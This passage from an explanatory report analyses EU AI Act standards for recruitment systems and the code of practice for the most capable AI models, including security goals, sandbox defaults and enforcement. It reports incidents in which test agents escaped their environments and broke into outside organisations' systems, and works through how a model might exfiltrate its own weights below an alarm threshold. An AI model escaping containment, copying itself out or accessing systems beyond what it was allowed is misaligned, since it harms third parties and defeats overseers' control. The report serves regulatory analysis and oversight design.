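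prEN 18228 covers what a particular system could do to people, while EN 18286 covers the staff, procedures and records a company needs to keep its systems compliant. CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) is intended mainly for organizations that sell high-risk systems or put them into service, in any sector. In the October 2025 draft, "quality" means compliance with the Act, whereas the general quality standard ISO 9001 also covers what customers expect. Senior managers must assign responsibility for risks to fundamental rights, and the holder of one specific role must approve the risk controls.

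The draft also says that the quality system's documentation should be common to all the provider's AI systems. An auditor could therefore confirm much of it without examining how the ranking system treats women. An employer that follows EN 18286 now gets a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but not for the fairness of its model.

The Commission asked for a new standard for managing AI because the goals and definitions of the existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, don't match the Act's. prEN 18228 similarly states that it is not for managing risks "faced by organizations". Passing a risk to an insurer, one of Shostack's options, makes sense if the risk is a lawsuit against the employer. But insurance doesn't help a woman who wasn't shortlisted, so the employer can't use it to reduce the risk to her to an acceptable level.

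### What an assessor could test

The draft of EN 18286 distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that a system meets its specified requirements. Validation also asks whether those requirements are adequate for the system's purpose. An assessor can verify much of the Act on a ranking system, as these illustrative checks for unfairness show:

| Article | Evidence to ask for | Test to run |
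|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | The limit on the shortlisting gap and the reasons for it | Repeat the paired test with new CVs |
| 10: data governance | The provider's check of its hiring records for bias | Recalculate interview rates for each group from the same records |
| 12: logging | Logs of scores and model versions | Pick 50 past applicants and find which version scored each one |
| 14: human oversight | Instructions for overruling a score | Plant some unfairly low scores and count how many recruiters notice |
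| 15: robustness | Safeguards against biased feedback | Update a copy of the model with skewed interview records and measure the change |

In the earlier example, the paired test had a standard error of about 0.7 of a percentage point with 2,000 pairs. A system whose true gap is exactly at the two-point limit will pass about half the time. An assessor who wants to be fairly sure that the true gap is below two points should subtract two standard errors from the limit and pass only systems with a measured gap of about 0.6 points or less (2 − 2 × 0.7). A provider that wants a higher pass mark can test more pairs. With 20,000 pairs, the standard error falls to about 0.22 and the pass mark rises to nearly 1.6.

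Validation is much harder because it reopens the dispute over acceptable risk. An assessor can confirm that the gap is below the employer's limit, but needs an outside benchmark to say that the limit is too high. Inspectors at US meat and poultry plants had the same difficulty with hazard plans. The draft lists optional activities that could help where rights are at stake, including consulting the people affected or groups that represent them, testing under real conditions, and review by independent experts. These would be more useful if the assessor chose whom to consult, because an employer can usually find an expert who will agree with it.

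The provider of a recruitment system is normally the first to assess it. National authorities can demand the documentation and investigate later, but by then an unfair system may have ranked applicants for years.

### Dates and the missing enforcement record

The high-risk rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems, including recruitment tools, from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July, postponed this by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For high-risk AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The requirements themselves still stand. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, mentions the late preparation of standards in explaining the change, which is further evidence of how much companies depend on standards that are officially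 voluntary.

No authority has therefore enforced Articles 8 to 15, and there are no fines, court rulings or incident figures to judge them by. Any predictions about whether providers will set strict limits on unfair ranking, or whether authorities will challenge lenient limits, are guesses based on other regimes.

The delay may not be long enough for the risk standard, prEN 18228. Germany's public consultation on it closed on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and the planned publication date is 30 March 2027. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If prEN 18228 is published on schedule and the Commission reviews it as quickly, it would be cited around the start of July 2027, leaving providers of recruitment systems five months to adapt.

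## The EU code for the most capable AI models: a named attacker and a default list

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, more than two years ahead of the rules for recruitment systems, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest duties, in Article 55, apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose harmful effects could spread widely. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, but the article mostly doesn't specify how.

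In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice drafted by independent experts. Its chapter on the most capable models, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), uses different methods for safety and security. For safety, the developer works out its own safeguards from the risks of its model, but for security it names the attackers it is defending against and then starts from a default list of measures.

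Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta has not signed. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, but the drafters warn that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. This is weaker than the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard provides. Companies that do not sign must show compliance another way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission's guidelines tell these companies to expect more requests for information.

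### From four risks to a decision on release

Every signatory must assess four specified risks. In three of them, a model helps people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, launch large-scale cyberattacks, or manipulate large populations or powerful decision-makers. The fourth is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Loss of control does not require a malicious user, so the code covers some unintended harm, which NIST's draft guide on misuse leaves out.

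The developer must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights. The four specified risks are therefore a minimum list of threats, and a developer can't skip one just because it thinks its model is harmless.

The rest of the safety method is threat-derived. Samwald and colleagues call its central step "risk modelling", which means setting out the pathways by which a risk could lead to harm. They say that people often use "threat modelling" for the same thing, but they avoid the term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. This hypothetical example, with invented numbers, follows one risk through the steps:

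| Step | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk (Measure 2.1) | Includes the four specified risks and looks for others | Harmful manipulation |
| Write scenarios (2.2) | Describes how the risk could materialise | A campaign uses the model to chat privately with a million voters |
| Evaluate the model (3.2) | Tests the relevant abilities | In a trial, 6 percent of people change their vote after a chat, against 4 percent after reading a leaflet |
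| Model and estimate the risk (3.3, 3.4) | Traces the path to harm and estimates its probability and severity | If the campaign reaches everyone, it changes 20,000 more votes than leaflets would |
| Set tiers (4.1) | Defines measurable levels of risk, at least one of which the model has not reached | The next tier starts at 8 percent |
| Decide (4.1, 4.2) | Adds a safety margin and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable | With a margin of one point, the model counts as 7 percent and can go on sale |

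The safety margin has to allow for weak tests, improvements in the model after the assessment, and users who get around the safeguards. A margin of one percentage point would be too small here. If 1,000 people took part in the chats, the standard error of the 6 percent figure is about 0.75 percentage points, so chance alone could account for a gap of 1.5 points.

As with the draft standard on risk management for high-risk systems, the developer sets the most important number itself. If 8 percent seems too close, it could set the next tier at 15 percent. The code limits this freedom by requiring the developer to justify its tiers in a written framework. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the unredacted framework shortly before release. The developer must also forecast when its models will pass the next tier, so moving the boundary later would be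 easy to spot. For risks other than the four, the developer may use other criteria if measurable tiers don't suit the risk.

If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of safeguards, including filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and releasing the model first to vetted users. None is compulsory, and the safeguards only have to be "appropriate", which includes holding up against people who try to defeat them.

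This seems right for a field where, as the drafters admit, nobody has settled which methods work best. A compulsory filter for dangerous text would do little about the election campaign, because each message could be polite and harmless on its own. But an assessor can't fault a developer for lacking a particular safeguard, and instead has to argue about the whole risk assessment.

### Naming the attacker

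The security half of the chapter deals mainly with theft and leaks. Someone who copies a model's parameters (weights) can run it without the developer's monitoring and may be able to remove its safeguards. Measure 6.1 therefore requires the developer to set a "Security Goal" specifying which attackers its security measures should stop.

A signatory to the code must set a security goal that covers "non-state external threats", whereas a vendor writing its own Common Criteria security target could assume there were no hostile outsiders. The glossary defines such a threat as an operation by roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on it, and who already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. If "several months" means six, €1 million comes to about €16,700 per person per month, before any other costs. This describes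 a professional criminal group, and an intelligence service could spend far more.

The goal must also cover insiders. In the glossary, possible insider threats include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models, for instance a model that copies its own parameters out of the company.

The last category, "other expected threat actors", is the weakest because it doesn't name foreign states, the obvious attackers for a very capable model. A developer might leave them out because it doesn't expect them to attack, or because it believes no company could hold off a determined intelligence service. The second belief may be correct, but the developer should then record theft by a state as a residual risk, since leaving states out of the security goal hides that risk.

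The reporting rules may require less explanation for leaving out an attacker than for departing from the default list. Under Measure 7.3, a developer must describe its security goal, explain how its measures meet the goal, and justify each departure from the list, such as replacing a policy on USB sticks. The measure doesn't expressly require it to explain why it left out an attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service, although its general duty to justify accepting the model's risks may cover this.

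### The default list

Appendix 4 of the chapter contains 25 objectives, each with a default measure:

| Group | Number of objectives | One of the objectives | Its default measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security | 4 | Reduce the risk that attackers exploit vulnerabilities | Regular software updates |
| Stored and transported parameters | 6 | Account for every copy | A secure register of the devices and places that hold them |
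| Interfaces to the parameters | 4 | Prevent unnecessary access | Explicit authorisation with multi-factor login, checked at least every six months |
| Insider threats | 4 | Reduce the risk of sabotage | Checks for tampering in the training data |
| Assurance | 7 | Detect suspicious activity | Monitoring tools on all networks and devices |

The general measures overlap with Cyber Essentials, and the case for listing them is the same, since they guard against common attacks. The entries in the appendix range from precise, such as encryption with at least 256-bit security, to open-ended, such as "frequent" red-teaming "as appropriate".

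Measure 6.2 makes the list a minimum. A developer must take whatever measures it needs to meet its security goal, "including" those in the appendix, so a developer that expects stronger attackers has to do more. But apart from the group on insiders, the appendix doesn't match measures to attackers, so readers can't tell which measures would stop the ten professionals, or whether all 25 together would be enough.

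A developer may phase in the measures as its model becomes more capable. It is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable model, which is sensible because a thief would gain little.

### A departure worked through

If a default doesn't suit a developer's organisation or systems, the developer may use an alternative that achieves the same objective. This resembles the customised approach in PCI DSS.

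Take the objective of reducing the risk that a model copies itself out of the company. The default is a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine, around the model. Suppose a developer runs AI agents directly on its research machines because virtual machines slow down its experiments. It decides instead to limit the data that can leave those machines to 2 gigabytes a day, with an alarm at 1 gigabyte. The model's parameters take up 2 terabytes. (All these figures are invented.)

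Copying the parameters out at the full rate would take 1,000 days. A model might compress them to a quarter of their size and stay just below the alarm threshold, which would take 500 days. The developer could include this calculation in its model report, along with the results of a red team's attempt to smuggle out a dummy file of the same size. The AI Office would want to know whether the limit covers every route, including staff laptops and storage shared with other companies. If it does, the alternative arguably meets the objective at least as well as an untested sandbox.

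But a sandbox also makes it harder for an agent to attack other people's computers, a protection that the written objective doesn't require. Such an attack may take only a few megabytes of traffic, so the data limit would barely slow it. A developer that used the data limit instead of a sandbox would meet the objective but lose that protection.

Under PCI DSS, an assessor has to test a substitute control before the company can pass. The code requires a developer to justify its substitute to the AI Office, but the developer can release the model without waiting for an answer.

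### Who can reject a weak security goal

The code doesn't give anyone outside the company the power to approve a security goal before release. The developer must send the AI Office its model report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, but the developer must send an interim report in the meantime. In the interim report, the developer has to explain why the risks are acceptable but doesn't have to include the security goal.

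Christoph explains that after a model's release, the AI Office can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate the model itself, or through independent experts, under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. The Commission can impose fines as large as those for high-risk systems. It can also accept a developer's promises and make them legally binding, which could be a good way to add an attacker to a security goal that doesn't name one. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the detailed rules on evaluations and fines, which took effect on 10 August 2026.

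The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers on every report. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Under the code, outsiders can check a model's safety better than its security. Before release, independent evaluators must test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. After release, the developer must give some outside evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. For security, the code calls for outside reviews only where the developer's expertise is "inadequate", and the developer is likely to judge that for itself.

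Employees may know better than anyone if a security goal is unrealistic. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office has launched a secure channel through which people who work with developers can report violations, though this helps only if somebody is willing to use it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups and their co-signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

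### Should developers publish their threat models?

Developers share most of a model report only with the AI Office. Signatories must publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Kohnfelder and Shostack argue for publishing threat models of software in general. Customers can compare the threats a supplier expected with the ones they worry about, and an obvious omission is a warning sign. Publication also lets outside experts point out mistakes and puts pressure on competitors. They accept that sharing a threat model in confidence brings some of these benefits but loses the wide review. A developer's report to the AI Office is close to this kind of confidential sharing. Their position paper relies on examples and doesn't measure whether publication improved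 anyone's security.

Kohnfelder and Shostack answer the usual objection that a published threat model gives attackers a roadmap. They say that a threat model describes how a company has secured its product, and that if disclosing it would be dangerous, the product probably has a flaw the company should fix. They add that determined attackers make their own roadmaps. Iran presumably kept the details of its Natanz nuclear facility secret, but this didn't prevent the Stuxnet attack. The example shows that secrecy can fail, but not how many other attacks it prevented.

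Their answer works fairly well for a security goal. If a developer said publicly that it defends against criminal groups but not states, foreign intelligence services would learn something they could probably find out anyway. Governments and customers would learn more, because they have fewer ways to check.

Publication works less well for the safety scenarios. A good scenario for a biological attack would identify the steps at which amateurs usually fail and how far the model could help with each. Publishing it could help an attacker even if the developer had done everything right, and no software update can remove that danger. Some ways of getting round a model's safeguards also have no known fix. Kohnfelder and Shostack suggest naming the threat and redacting sensitive details of the defence. For biological scenarios, a developer would have to redact parts of the threat as well.

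A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to publish the attackers named in the security goal, the risk tiers, and a list of the defaults it replaced, while keeping the detailed scenarios confidential. The code permits this but doesn't require it. Kohnfelder and Shostack warn against a "published" threat model that is just one sentence saying the company has dealt with every threat. The code calls only for "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, so a public summary could be nearly as uninformative.

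### A checklist for an open-ended duty

Some of the code's broader duties are already turning into lists. Commitment 8 requires a developer to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk, give those people enough resources and promote "a healthy risk culture". Under Measure 8.1, a developer normally meets the first of these duties if, for example, a board committee oversees the risks and the executive who monitors them doesn't also run research or products.

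In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the commitment. It focuses on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and offers a "detailed checklist" for that measure.

A checklist suits Commitment 8 because AI companies' management structures probably differ less than their models' risks, and an assessor can easily confirm whether one executive holds two conflicting jobs. A similar list of approved risk scenarios would be more dangerous, because developers could copy the scenarios without asking what their own models might do. Even for Commitment 8, a company could complete the organisation chart and still ignore the person in charge of risk, much as US agencies earned good FISMA grades with paperwork.

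### The July 2026 break-in

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had signed the code, so the case is a useful test of the code's design, though the measure that should have applied is much easier to find in hindsight.

The default list includes the most relevant control, a sandbox, but only to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. An agent can attack another company while its parameters stay where they are. A developer with the default in place could also still have suffered the break-in, because the appendix doesn't specify how strong a sandbox must be.

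The named attackers only partly cover AI agents. The code counts AI models as possible insider threats, so a developer following it has to consider its own model a possible attacker. But the security commitment deals with the theft, unauthorised release and unauthorised access of models, which makes the developer the assumed victim. It is also debatable whether an agent that is only pursuing its task too hard is conducting a "hostile operation".

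Loss of control is the risk that best fits this case. Developers must assess it, and the code lists relevant possible sources of risk, including skill at cyberattacks, the ability to evade human oversight, access to tools, and "lawlessness", meaning a tendency to act without reasonable regard to legal duties. A developer that worked through them would have had good reason to write a scenario in which an agent leaves a test and attacks someone. But the developer decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, and the public has no right to see whether it wrote this one.

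Even with the scenario written down, the developer would have to choose the right safeguard. None of the eight examples in Measure 5.1 mentions isolating a model during tests, and the closest is monitoring its outputs. The developer would have to connect a scenario from the safety half of the chapter with a sandbox from the security half. The code doesn't expressly require a record linking each scenario to its controls.

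A requirement derived from this threat might say that no agent with strong hacking skills may enter a test environment until a red team has spent ten days (an invented figure) trying to reach the internet from inside it and failed. The code, by contrast, requires a full risk assessment only before a model goes on the market. During development, the developer must run lighter evaluations at points it chooses, so it could start a dangerous test before anyone had done the full analysis.

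If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, the code also requires the developer to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of that involvement. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This doesn't prove that OpenAI missed the deadline, since it could have published the post before the five days were up. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers such tests.

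### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, who represents AI developers in the EU, had found the earlier supervision very cooperative. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said it had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

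Virkkunen described the requests, which covered security, external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models, in two speeches in October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the security questions were about whether models run in environments they can't break out of. This goes beyond the appendix because it concerns whether the sandbox works. On 9 October, the day of the first speech, the European Commission also held a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents and whether people can still monitor new models.

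OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests. Anthropic had reported that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin relays. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. If the companies answer fully, the AI Office will be able to compare their earlier risk scenarios with what their agents did, which nobody outside the companies could do before.

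Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has not yet found that either company broke the rules, and no outsider knows whether it has ever objected to a security goal.

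The first dispute may be about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but several lawyers doubt that the Act extends that far. Samwald and colleagues wrote the code to cover a model's whole life, including development before release. But the code is only a way to show compliance with the Act. If the exemption covers the tests, the AI Office probably can't fine a company for breaking the code's commitments during them.
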